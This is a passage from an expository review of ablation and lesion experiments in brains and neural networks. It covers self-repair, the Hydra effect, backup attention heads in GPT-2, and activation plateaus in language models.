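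The comparison is limited because the processor is deterministic, lacks most of a brain's redundancy, and doesn't reorganise itself after damage. Its lesions are therefore easier to interpret than lesions in a brain, which makes the failure to understand the processor through lesions discouraging. But the processor can't show how other parts compensate for damage, which is the main reason that a single lesion in a brain can make an important part look unnecessary.

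### Silencing one hemisphere and then both

In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) observed compensation in mice as it happened. They trained the mice to wait through a short delay before licking left or right. During the delay, many neurons in the premotor cortex, an area that prepares movements, fire differently depending on which way the mouse is about to lick. The researchers used light to silence this area in one hemisphere for part of the delay. Afterwards, the difference in firing between left and right trials quickly returned. The activity that guides the coming movement was restored, but other effects of the silencing could persist.

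When the researchers silenced both hemispheres, the difference between left and right trials did not return, so the information needed to repair one side had come from the other. When they cut the fibres that connect the hemispheres, each side could still maintain the plan on its own. The hemispheres are like the two units that both carry a signal, except that here an intact copy also restores a damaged one.

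This experiment is much better evidence of meaning than the survival of a behaviour alone, because the researchers knew which activity predicted the movement, saw that activity return, and found where the correction came from. If they had not known which way the mice were going to lick, they would have struggled to identify which part of the activity the brain had restored.

Not every study can distinguish compensation from redundancy. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* describes silencing two areas that control a mouse's front limbs. During a delay, mice could still discriminate between stimuli when either area was silenced. During the response period, silencing both areas impaired performance more than silencing one. The paper leaves open whether other areas compensated for the silenced one or the two areas had redundant roles.

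Behaviour can also recover when the original neural activity only partly returns. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently silenced a fraction of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit that zebra finches need for singing. The birds' song was badly disrupted for about two months and then recovered, although the circuit's activity returned only partly to normal. The mice recovered within a single trial, too quickly for relearning, but the finches had two months, enough time to find a different way of producing the same song. Examining only the song would not reveal that the circuit had changed.

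### Selective units in image classifiers

Artificial networks allow much more thorough lesion experiments. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used them to test a common assumption about image classifiers. Researchers had found units that respond mainly to one class of image, such as dogs, and these units attract attention because they are easy to interpret. Morcos and colleagues asked whether they were also important. They measured a unit's selectivity by

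$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}},$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average activity for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0.

They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's loss increased on test images. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, selectivity was almost unrelated to importance (a correlation of 0.095), and removing many of the highly selective units made little difference. In networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to be less important. In a larger network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than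 removing unselective ones.

A unit that carries a little information about every class can be useful but still have a low selectivity score. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information, which should identify such units, and found qualitatively similar results.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou and colleagues (2018) measured accuracy on each class separately. Removing one unit barely changed overall accuracy but considerably reduced accuracy on some classes. To test whether this was specific to units or true of any direction in activation space, they randomly rotated the activations and removed one of the rotated coordinates. Units were more specialised for particular classes than these random directions, but the two differed little in their effect on overall accuracy.

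The two studies are consistent because an average over many classes hides damage to a few. Suppose a classifier is 70% accurate on each of 1,000 equally common classes, and removing one unit reduces its accuracy on five of them to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.15 percentage points. The drop can be even smaller if the network now correctly labels some images it used to assign wrongly to those five classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that Zhou and colleagues found gains in other classes, which often left overall accuracy unchanged. So a unit can have little effect on overall accuracy and still be important for recognising a particular kind of object.

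Averaging does not explain everything, however. Each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so a loss of 30 points on one class would reduce overall accuracy by three points, which is hard to miss. Yet Morcos and colleagues found the negative correlation on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues also found that the class that lost accuracy when a unit was removed was not always the one for which the unit was selective. What most activates a unit therefore did not reliably predict what the network would lose without it.

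Later work has not settled the matter. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Kanda and colleagues replicated the finding that networks with more selective units do not generalise better. Another group confirmed the results for single units, but when they removed units cumulatively, they found signs that selectivity was useful, perhaps because redundancy hides the effect of removing just one. Ukita found that units selective for the orientation of edges, a much simpler property than class, were more important than units that were not. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units were important for most classes, some for only a few, and some for none.

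Leavitt and Morcos think that single-unit ablation may be the reason for these conflicts. They add that ablation can show whether a trained network uses a selective unit, but not whether the network needed to develop selective units to perform well, which is one of the main questions. To answer it, a researcher has to intervene during training and compare networks that developed different amounts of selectivity.

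### Robust networks and memorised labels

Morcos and colleagues also tested whole networks, and the results give more support to the idea that robustness indicates structure. They trained some networks on correctly labelled images and others on images with partly or completely shuffled labels. Shuffled labels have no pattern to learn, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. The researchers then removed increasing numbers of units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels generally lost accuracy sooner. They were also more sensitive to noise added to all their units.

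The reasoning behind the experiment is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, so a random disturbance is more likely to hit something that matters in a network that memorises. Shuffled labels are an extreme case, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. The networks had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights). The five that generalised best to new images withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

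In these experiments, robustness to ablation is evidence that the network as a whole has learned something general. A robust network still performs well after losing many units because it relies little on any one of them, so we cannot use its robustness to identify meaningful units.

Even for whole networks, robustness does not prove structure, because training can produce it directly. Morcos and colleagues trained networks to memorise completely shuffled labels using dropout, which switches off a random fraction of units at each training step. They expected such a network to keep just enough copies of its information to withstand the dropout, and the results were consistent with this. The networks lost little accuracy until the researchers had removed about the same fraction of units as dropout had switched off (between 10% and 30%). Beyond that point, their accuracy fell much faster than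 that of networks trained on true labels. A researcher who removed only a tenth of the units from a network trained with 30% dropout could not have told whether it had memorised random labels or learned real patterns.

### Do the parts left after pruning make more sense?

Pruning is a more drastic form of ablation. Engineers remove a large share of a network's weights to make it smaller, then train it a little more to restore its accuracy. If accidental parts are easier to lose than meaningful ones, pruning should make the network easier to interpret.

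In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested whether pruning makes ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, more interpretable, less interpretable, or neither. They pruned the network in steps of 20% and used a method called network dissection to count the units that responded to concepts people have names for. Pruning did not reduce interpretability until the network had lost so many weights that its accuracy also declined. Frankle and Bau took this as evidence that pruning makes no substantial difference to interpretability.

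This result counts against the expectation that pruning removes the meaningless parts of a network, but it only indirectly tests whether the parts that survive are meaningful. Frankle and Bau removed individual weights, so the pruned network had as many units as the original, and none had been selected for surviving. The extra training could also have changed what the remaining weights did. The work on selective units suggests that a unit matching a human concept may be unimportant to the network, so counting such units measures how interpretable the network is, not how much it depends on them. In a related finding, *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning made a vision transformer's weights more modular but not its computation.

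### Naming errors after stroke

Neuropsychology began with the study of aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. People with aphasia make characteristic mistakes when they name pictures. For a picture of a butterfly, one person might say "moth" (a semantic error), another "buttercup" (a formal error, meaning a real word that sounds similar) and another "flitterfly" (a neologism). *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, July 2026) reports an attempt to produce the same mistakes by damaging LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images.

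The researchers left the part that processes images intact and damaged one of the language model's 40 layers at a time. In that layer they chose between 10% and 100% of the units and multiplied each of the associated weights by $1 + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and a standard deviation $\sigma$ between 1.1 and 2.0. The damage is severe even at the lowest noise level, where about 18% of the affected weights change sign. At the highest level, about 31% do. The combinations of layer, proportion and noise level gave 4,000 conditions. The researchers ran each condition with 50 random choices of units and noise, for a total of 200,000 runs, and each run used the 158 pictures that the undamaged model had named correctly.

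The model's mistakes changed in an orderly way as the damage increased. If we measure severity by multiplying the noise level by the proportion of units affected, correct answers fell from 96.5% at the mildest damage to 0.6% at the most severe, and passed 50% at a severity of 0.73 (for example, a noise level of about 1.5 in half the units). The layer mattered too:

| Damaged layers | What happened as damage increased | Average accuracy at one end |
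|---|---|---|
| Early (0–9) | Rapid collapse into neologisms and failures to answer | 20.2% at layer 0 |
| Late (30–39) | Gradual change from correct answers to semantic errors and then neologisms | 71.9% at layer 39 |

Later layers depend on the output of early ones, so damage to an early layer can disrupt all the processing that follows, whatever that layer normally does. Damage to the last layer can disrupt only the final step. Loss of naming after damage to the early layers therefore doesn't show that naming takes place there.

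Yang and colleagues then compared the damaged models with 278 people with aphasia. They sorted answers into seven categories (correct answers, five kinds of wrong word, and failures to answer) and, for each person, looked for a run with matching counts. A count matched if it fell within the variation people show when they take the same test twice. For 97.8% of the people, they found a run that matched in at least six categories.

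That figure greatly overstates the fit because it uses the best match for each patient out of 200,000 runs. When the researchers took the median over the 50 random choices for a given condition, the share of patients matched fell to 55.8%. To test whether the combinations of errors mattered, they compared the model's real conditions with artificial ones made by drawing each category's count independently. With five conditions to choose from, the real ones matched 34.9% of patients in at least six categories, and the artificial ones matched 25.8%. For matches in at least five categories, the real conditions had no advantage (62.7% against 63.4%). The model's errors seem to combine somewhat as patients' errors do, but much of the matching requires only counts in the right range. The comparison does not show how many patients an artificial set would match if it also had 200,000 chances.

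Formal errors, in which a person says a real word that sounds like the target, made up about 38% of answers among patients who mainly made errors of that kind. In the model, they made up no more than about 8%, even when its most susceptible layer was damaged. Yang and colleagues argue that the model does not index real words by sound, so damage produces non-words that resemble the target but rarely real words that do. This explanation is plausible, but they have yet to test it by damaging a model that processes the sounds of words.

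Other evidence is less favourable to the comparison. Yang and colleagues cite work by Roll and colleagues (2026), who damaged five text-only models and found that the symptoms were largely distinct from human aphasia. The two teams used different tasks, kinds of damage and standards for a match, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But the type of damage clearly matters. In a preliminary comparison with 81 patients, Yang and colleagues used noise to match 80.7% of them in at least six categories, but matched only about 55% when they removed the units or set their weights to zero. They chose noise partly because it matched patients better, so the match does not independently support that choice.

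Yang and colleagues claim only that the damaged model's outputs match those of patients, and they say explicitly that this does not imply a matching mechanism. Their control experiment supports this caution. When they damaged only units that were especially active during picture naming, they matched patients about as well as when they chose units from the whole layer. So the match does not depend on damaging the units most involved in the task, and we cannot infer from a good match which function a patient's stroke damaged. A harder test, which Yang and colleagues have not yet tried, would be to keep the damage that best reproduces a patient's naming errors unchanged and see whether the model also predicts how that patient repeats words or understands speech.

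## Why do language models keep working when parts are removed?

Cleanly removing one part of a language model often changes its output very little, even when that part was contributing strongly to the answer, whereas noise disabled LLaVA's early layers. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers one at a time, or swapped neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 models and four models from the open Pythia family. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining.

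The first layer was an exception. Without it, the models became extremely uncertain about the next token. Lad and colleagues think this layer works more like an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. The middle layers tolerated both deletion and swapping, and swapping did less harm, which suggests that some layers' operations can run in either order.

Lad and colleagues suspect that the residual stream is partly responsible. Because layers add to a running sum, training can produce many short, parallel routes through the network, and the others remain when one is lost. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, and they attribute this to GPT-2's smaller layers and its training with dropout. GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 410M both have 24 layers and are similar in size, so comparing them would help separate the explanations.

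Researchers compare what a part contributes with what the model loses without it to see whether the remaining layers change what they do after a deletion.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A language model uses its final residual stream to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. A part of the model can raise the correct token's logit by writing to that stream or by supplying information to later parts. Its direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit. The total effect of ablating it is the full change in the logit, including changes that come through later parts.

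Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, study attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention sublayer. They define self-repair as the difference between two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{head}.$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total effect of the ablation on the correct token's logit, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{head}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and ablation reduces it to zero. If the logit falls by only 0.3, self-repair is $-0.3 - (-1.0) = 0.7$, so changes elsewhere made up for 0.7 of the loss. If the logit falls by 1.4, self-repair is −0.4, meaning that later parts also work worse without the head, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

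Self-repair in this sense includes any later change that offsets the loss, whether or not the model has a mechanism for detecting damage.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They expected the effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, since ablation should also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller.

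In Chinchilla, ablating an attention layer with a large direct effect often caused a later attention layer to increase its contribution. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late multilayer perceptrons, which lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

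A toy model in the same paper shows why the two changes are easy to confuse. Let an input $u$ set a part's output to $x = u$, and let the final output be

$$y = x + f(x, u).$$

Suppose an earlier part of a model outputs $x$, a later part outputs $f$, and their sum is $y = x + f$. If $f = -x$, the later part cancels the earlier one and $y$ is always zero. If instead $f$ is zero when $x$ has its normal value $u$, and $u$ when $x$ is zero, the later part acts as a backup and $y$ is $u$ either way. Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, so we cannot tell from this ablation alone whether a backup took over or a cancellation stopped.

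McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, ranking components by the damage their removal causes would place some of the most important ones too low.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Because removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention and factual prompts are a narrow test, Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B on one million tokens of its training data. Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

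One mechanism they found involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Ablating a head often shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets amplified. If only this normalisation comes after the head, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{head}.$$

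If the correct token has a logit of 15, a head has a direct effect of 1.0, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by $0.30 - 1.02 = -0.72$. Without the 2% change in scale, the logit would have fallen by 1.0, so the change offsets 0.28 of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat the figure as a rough guide, partly because they had to cap extreme values at 0% and 100%.

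They also found neurons that partly cancel a head's output, and this cancellation weakens when the head is removed. A few neurons often accounted for much of the weakening, but which ones depended on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

More speculatively, Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers each reduce the remaining error in a draft prediction. If one head fails to do a job, the residual stream still contains the information that the job needs doing, and a later head can respond to it. On this view, self-repair is a by-product of how the model normally works.

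### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, agree that no special repair process is needed, but disagree that self-repair has no single explanation. They argue that the compensating parts respond to the ablated part in the same way before and after the ablation. They think ablation researchers missed this because removing a part tests only one level of disturbance.

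They studied four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in one detail and had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. If a core neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

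$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements' activations, and −1 gives it the partner statement's value.

Standard ablations apply doses that the experimenter didn't choose. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so its signal is a deviation of 2 from the midpoint of 4. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which pushes its activation well past the false statement's value of 2. For the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which doubles the neuron's signal instead of removing it.

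At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much another neuron or direction $r$ contributed to the right answer. They replaced its activation with the value it took on the partner statement, with the partner's core at the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution was approximately

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

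They call $r$ a counterweight if its slope $\gamma_r$ is negative and a relay if it is positive. One counterweight neuron in Gemma 2 has a slope of −0.73 and an $\text{own}_r$ of −0.33 on true statements, so it contributes −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at a dose of 0 and +0.40 at a dose of −1. Someone who ablated the core would see this neuron's contribution rise and might call it a backup, although its response to the core had not changed.

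The core could influence 81 directions, and 68 of them had slopes that differed reliably from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen directions that promote or suppress words related to truth, so these proportions may not hold for the rest of the network.

The evidence that the response is smooth is stronger than the evidence that it is linear. Lines fitted to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65–91% of the variance at 0.5 and −0.5, depending on the model, but a curve through the same three points predicted the new results better. A smooth response is still evidence against a backup that switches on only when the core fails.

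Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the task of working out that John gave the drink to Mary. Other researchers had already mapped the circuit for this task. In it, attention heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output, and backup name movers do more when the main ones are missing. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of two name movers and measured the circuit's ten heads in later layers.

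Seven of the ten heads followed the law, all with negative slopes, so the law fits this circuit. But the steepest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a head already known to suppress the token the model is about to predict. The steepest slope among the backup name movers was −0.13, and two of the seven backups that could be tested showed no measurable response.

In their experiments, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, which also differs from Rushing and Nanda's result. The two figures come from different interventions. Replacing an activation with its value on a similar statement does not necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas removing a head often does, so normalisation may matter a great deal when heads are removed and hardly at all when activations are replaced.

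### Neighbouring layers that partly cancel

Opposition inside undamaged models extends beyond a few neurons. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures the cosine similarity between what successive layers write to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. If layers only built on one another, the similarity should be zero or positive.

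In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively related. If two neighbouring layers output vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the later output cancels a fifth of the earlier one, while the rest of it points in other directions.

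This pattern develops during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through, but it had appeared by 21% and then strengthened and spread to more layers.

Patrawala and colleagues tested for a causal link by multiplying one layer's contribution by factors between 0 and 2 before it reached the next layer. The next layer's cancelling effect grew almost linearly with the size of the contribution. When they removed the contribution completely, the similarity between it and the next layer's output became positive in some layers, mostly early ones, so the next layer was adding back some of what was missing. If it had only stopped cancelling, we would expect a similarity near zero. The researchers caution that this extra compensation may have a separate cause.

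The cancellation is also selective. Among the directions that carried most of a layer's contribution, the next layer tended either to cancel a direction almost completely or to strengthen it by about half. The paper suggests that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but it does not test this. If this is right, some features that a sparse autoencoder finds in one layer's output last for only one layer.

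Cancellation between neighbours cannot explain self-repair in general, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find such cancellation in GPT-2, which has the best-known backup heads, or in Microsoft's Phi models. They suggest that dropout may have prevented it in both families. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout made GPT-2 more redundant. Both could be true, but these studies compared existing models that differ in many other ways. Training otherwise identical models with and without dropout would be a better test.

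### What a small ablation effect can mean

If ablating part P barely changes the answer, P may be unused, another part Q may duplicate it, Q may compensate when P is missing, or Q may have been opposing P all along. As in the example of the three units, ablating Q as well can distinguish a duplicated part from an unused one. Another test is to ablate P while holding Q at its output from the intact model. The table gives the change in the correct token's logit for an idealised version of each case.

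| Relationship | Ablate P | Ablate Q | Ablate both | Ablate P, hold Q fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part is used | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both carry the signal and either is enough | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Q contributes only when P is missing | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| P adds 1.0 and Q cancels 0.7 of it | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −1.0 |

The last row shows the same 0.7 of self-repair as the earlier worked case. Only the fixed-output test distinguishes a duplicate from a backup that was inactive. Ablating Q alone distinguishes a backup from an opponent, because removing an opponent improves the answer. Real parts may combine these roles, so actual results will rarely be this clear.

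### Removing the likely substitutes together

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, applied both kinds of test to the name movers in GPT-2 Small. In the intact model, the logit for the correct name was 2.57 higher than the logit for the other name. Ablating the three main name movers reduced this gap to 2.29. Ablating them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the gap fell by 0.57 more than when they ablated the name movers alone, so the change in the backups made up for part of the loss.

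In the same experiment, the backups' combined direct effect was +0.57 in favour of the correct name in the intact model and +1.68 without the name movers. The backups were already active in the intact model, as the dose account predicts, but as a group they were helping the correct answer rather than opposing it. By Ahmad and colleagues' definition, a head whose help grows as the core's signal weakens still counts as a counterweight, because its slope is negative. Their law may therefore describe these heads correctly, but their claim that self-repair is the release of existing opposition does not. The comparison isn't exact, because Ahmad and colleagues changed two name movers instead of removing three and measured total rather than direct effects.

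Gong and colleagues also turned joint ablation into a way of finding backups. For a set $\mathcal S$ of known important parts and a candidate $u$, they calculate

$$\text{comp}_u(\mathcal S) = \mathcal E(\delta z_{u \mid \mathcal S}) - \mathcal E(\delta z_u).$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from ablating $u$ in the intact model, $\delta z_{u \mid \mathcal S}$ is the change from ablating it after removing $\mathcal S$, and $\mathcal E$ measures the size of a change. A backup gets a positive score because it matters more once the main parts are gone. Part Q in the table's last row would get a negative score because it has nothing left to cancel.

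They prove that this second measurement is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose the logits are

$$z = z_{base} + [q + (1 - q)\,a_b]\,w,$$

where $q$ is 1 while the main parts are present and 0 after their removal, $a_b$ is the backup's activation, and $w$ is the change in the logits that the signal produces. While $q = 1$, the backup's activation has no influence on the output. An irrelevant part with the same activation would look identical in any test that examines the parts of the intact model one at a time.

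On the name-mover task, the score ranks a randomly chosen known backup above another randomly chosen head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The comparison somewhat favours the new score, because earlier researchers had identified the backups by a similar experiment. The fixed-output test avoids this problem. Holding the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs reduced the model's preference by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the result for random heads varied widely.

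Which heads are in the removed set $\mathcal S$ matters more than how much damage their removal causes. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the score no longer identified the name movers' backups. In tests on other mechanisms, higher scores tended to go with more measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average agreement between the two rankings was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. The method is therefore much better established for name movers than for language models in general.

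This method takes little compute when the important heads, $\mathcal S$, are already known. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so if $\mathcal S$ contains three, scoring the other 141 takes 284 passes through the test prompts, whereas testing every pair of heads would require 10,296 joint ablations. But the method can't be used without knowing $\mathcal S$. If a researcher knows only that removing a certain head had no effect, ablating it together with each of the other heads would reveal a substitute only if no third head could do the same job.

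## What happens when a language model's activations are disturbed?

Instead of removing a part, a researcher can leave the whole model in place and change the activation that passes from one layer to the next. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, did this near the start of GPT-2 Small. They took the residual stream at the last token of a short text and rotated it without changing its length. If $a$ is the activation, $d_\perp$ is a perpendicular direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the angle, the disturbed activation is

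$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\, a + \sin(\alpha)\, \lVert a\rVert\, d_\perp.$$

They then ran the remaining layers and compared the result with an undisturbed run.

Rotating the activation from a real text barely changed the model's predictions until the angle reached about 40°, a large disturbance that moves the activation by 68% of its own length. Rotating a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations began to change the predictions at once. The region around a real activation where predictions barely change is called an activation plateau.

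Shinkle and Heimersheim (*Activation plateaus*, 2025) traced where the flatness comes from in GPT-2 Large. They took two texts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved the activation from its value for the first text to its value for the second. The later layers at first stayed close to their state for the first text, forming a plateau, then jumped to their state for the second. Each additional layer made the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper. Holding the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons fixed along the whole path removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without normalisation, so they do not require the rescaling that explains some self-repair. However, that version had been fine-tuned from a model with normalisation, and a model trained without it from the start might behave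 differently.

Plateaus are unsurprising because a good language model should make similar predictions for similar texts. Activations close to a real one should therefore usually lead to similar outputs. To learn anything about representations, researchers need to know where the plateaus end and which disturbances most easily push activations past their edges.

### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mapped the edges by moving between pairs of texts in the OLMo and Qwen2 families of models. Let $A$ and $B$ be the activations of two texts after the first layer, and let $F$ be the rest of the model up to its last layer. They measured

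$$d(t) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + t(B - A))\rVert$$

as $t$ went from 0 to 1. A straight line would mean that the output changes at a steady rate. A curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again suggests two stable regions with a boundary between them.

For 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, the curves were nearly straight in models with random weights. They became steeper as training went on and were steeper in larger models. The regions therefore come from training, not from the architecture alone. They are also large, since a path between two texts typically crossed only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of the gates in the model's last layer switched sign along the way.

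Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions follow differences in meaning. In their examples, changing the last word of "a cloud of dust" to "mist" gave a nearly straight line, which they take to mean that both texts lie in one region. Texts ending in "the street was very" and "the street was in" gave a sharp jump. But they chose only three similar and three dissimilar pairs, and in one of the dissimilar pairs a woman picks up the phone "to call her" or "to call him". Those two texts mean nearly the same thing but differ much more in what comes next, since the model's top prediction was "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him".

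The regions may therefore correspond more closely to the model's predictions than to meaning. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also weaker in the larger Qwen2 models, and Janiak and colleagues suspect that more capable models predict different continuations even for very similar texts. They report that a larger analysis of text pairs supports the link with meaning, but texts with similar meanings usually have similar continuations, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

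### Noise from overlapping features

Heimersheim and Mendel were looking for plateaus because a theory of superposition had led them to expect some. Suppose features have directions $W_i$ of length 1, and a later layer reads feature $j$ by projecting the activation onto $W_j$. It gets

$$W_j \cdot \sum_i x_i W_i = x_j + \sum_{i \neq j} x_i\, (W_i \cdot W_j).$$

The last term is interference from the other features. If 25 of them are active at strength 1, and each overlaps with feature $j$ by 0.04 with a random sign, the interference is typically about 0.2 even when feature $j$ is absent.

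A network that only stores overlapping features can tolerate noisy readings of them. But if it uses those readings to compute new features that also overlap, the errors can grow from layer to layer. In a 2024 theoretical paper, Hänni and colleagues argued that a network computing in superposition must therefore correct errors by suppressing interference while preserving real signals.

A layer could resist disturbances by ignoring weak readings, for example by treating any reading below 0.5 as zero. A disturbance of length 1 spread evenly over 100 perpendicular features changes each reading by only 0.1, so the layer removes all of it. A disturbance of the same length along a single feature changes that feature's reading by 1 and gets through. If language models do something similar, they should tolerate disturbances in most directions but respond to smaller ones along their own features.

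### Which random direction is a fair comparison?

Testing this prediction requires comparing feature directions with directions that are not features, and the early experiments show that this comparison is easy to get wrong. Heimersheim and Mendel used the direction from one real activation towards another as a rough substitute for a feature direction. GPT-2's output changed after a smaller disturbance in such a direction than in the direction of a random vector drawn from a distribution with a realistic mean and covariance.

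Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this test. A direction of the form $x_{target} - x_{base}$ subtracts the original activation, so moving along it partly erases that activation. When they instead used the difference between two other activations, the disturbances had smaller effects, and the gap between real and random activations almost disappeared. Heimersheim has since written in a note added to the original report that he is less confident in its result about sensitive directions.

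The choice of baseline also changed a conclusion about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Lee and Heimersheim report that Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with their SAE reconstructions and found that this changed the predictions much more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee therefore called the reconstruction errors pathological. His random directions were isotropic, meaning every direction was equally likely, whereas real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, so an isotropic disturbance puts on average 6.5% of its squared length into any given 50 of them. If the model relies mostly on those 50, isotropic noise is an unusually mild disturbance.

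Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison using differences between random activations with realistic covariance as the disturbances. At layer 6, these changed the predictions about as much as the SAE errors did. The match was less close at some other layers, and they could not explain why. For every SAE they tried, disturbances along feature directions had more effect than isotropic noise. Whether they also had more effect than the random differences depended on the kind of SAE and on how many features it used at a time.

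Lee and Heimersheim's result removes a reason to think that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but the errors can still be non-random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector, so the errors may contain information that the SAE has systematically missed.

### Pure directions and mixtures

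Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoid much of the baseline problem by comparing directions with mixtures of those directions. If a model is more sensitive to its features than to other directions, a perturbation along a mixture of two features should need to be larger than one along either feature alone to have the same effect.

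Their main experiments used Google's Gemma-2-9B. They rotated activations at layer 2 and measured how far the state moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. For each direction they recorded the plateau-breaking angle, the rotation at which the change first exceeded a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest response that both could reach. They then mixed the two directions, which they had first made perpendicular, as $\cos(\varphi)\, d_1 + \sin(\varphi)\, d_2$.

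They assume that the response to a disturbance $v$ depends on

$$\sum_i w_i\, \lvert f_i \cdot v\rvert^p,$$

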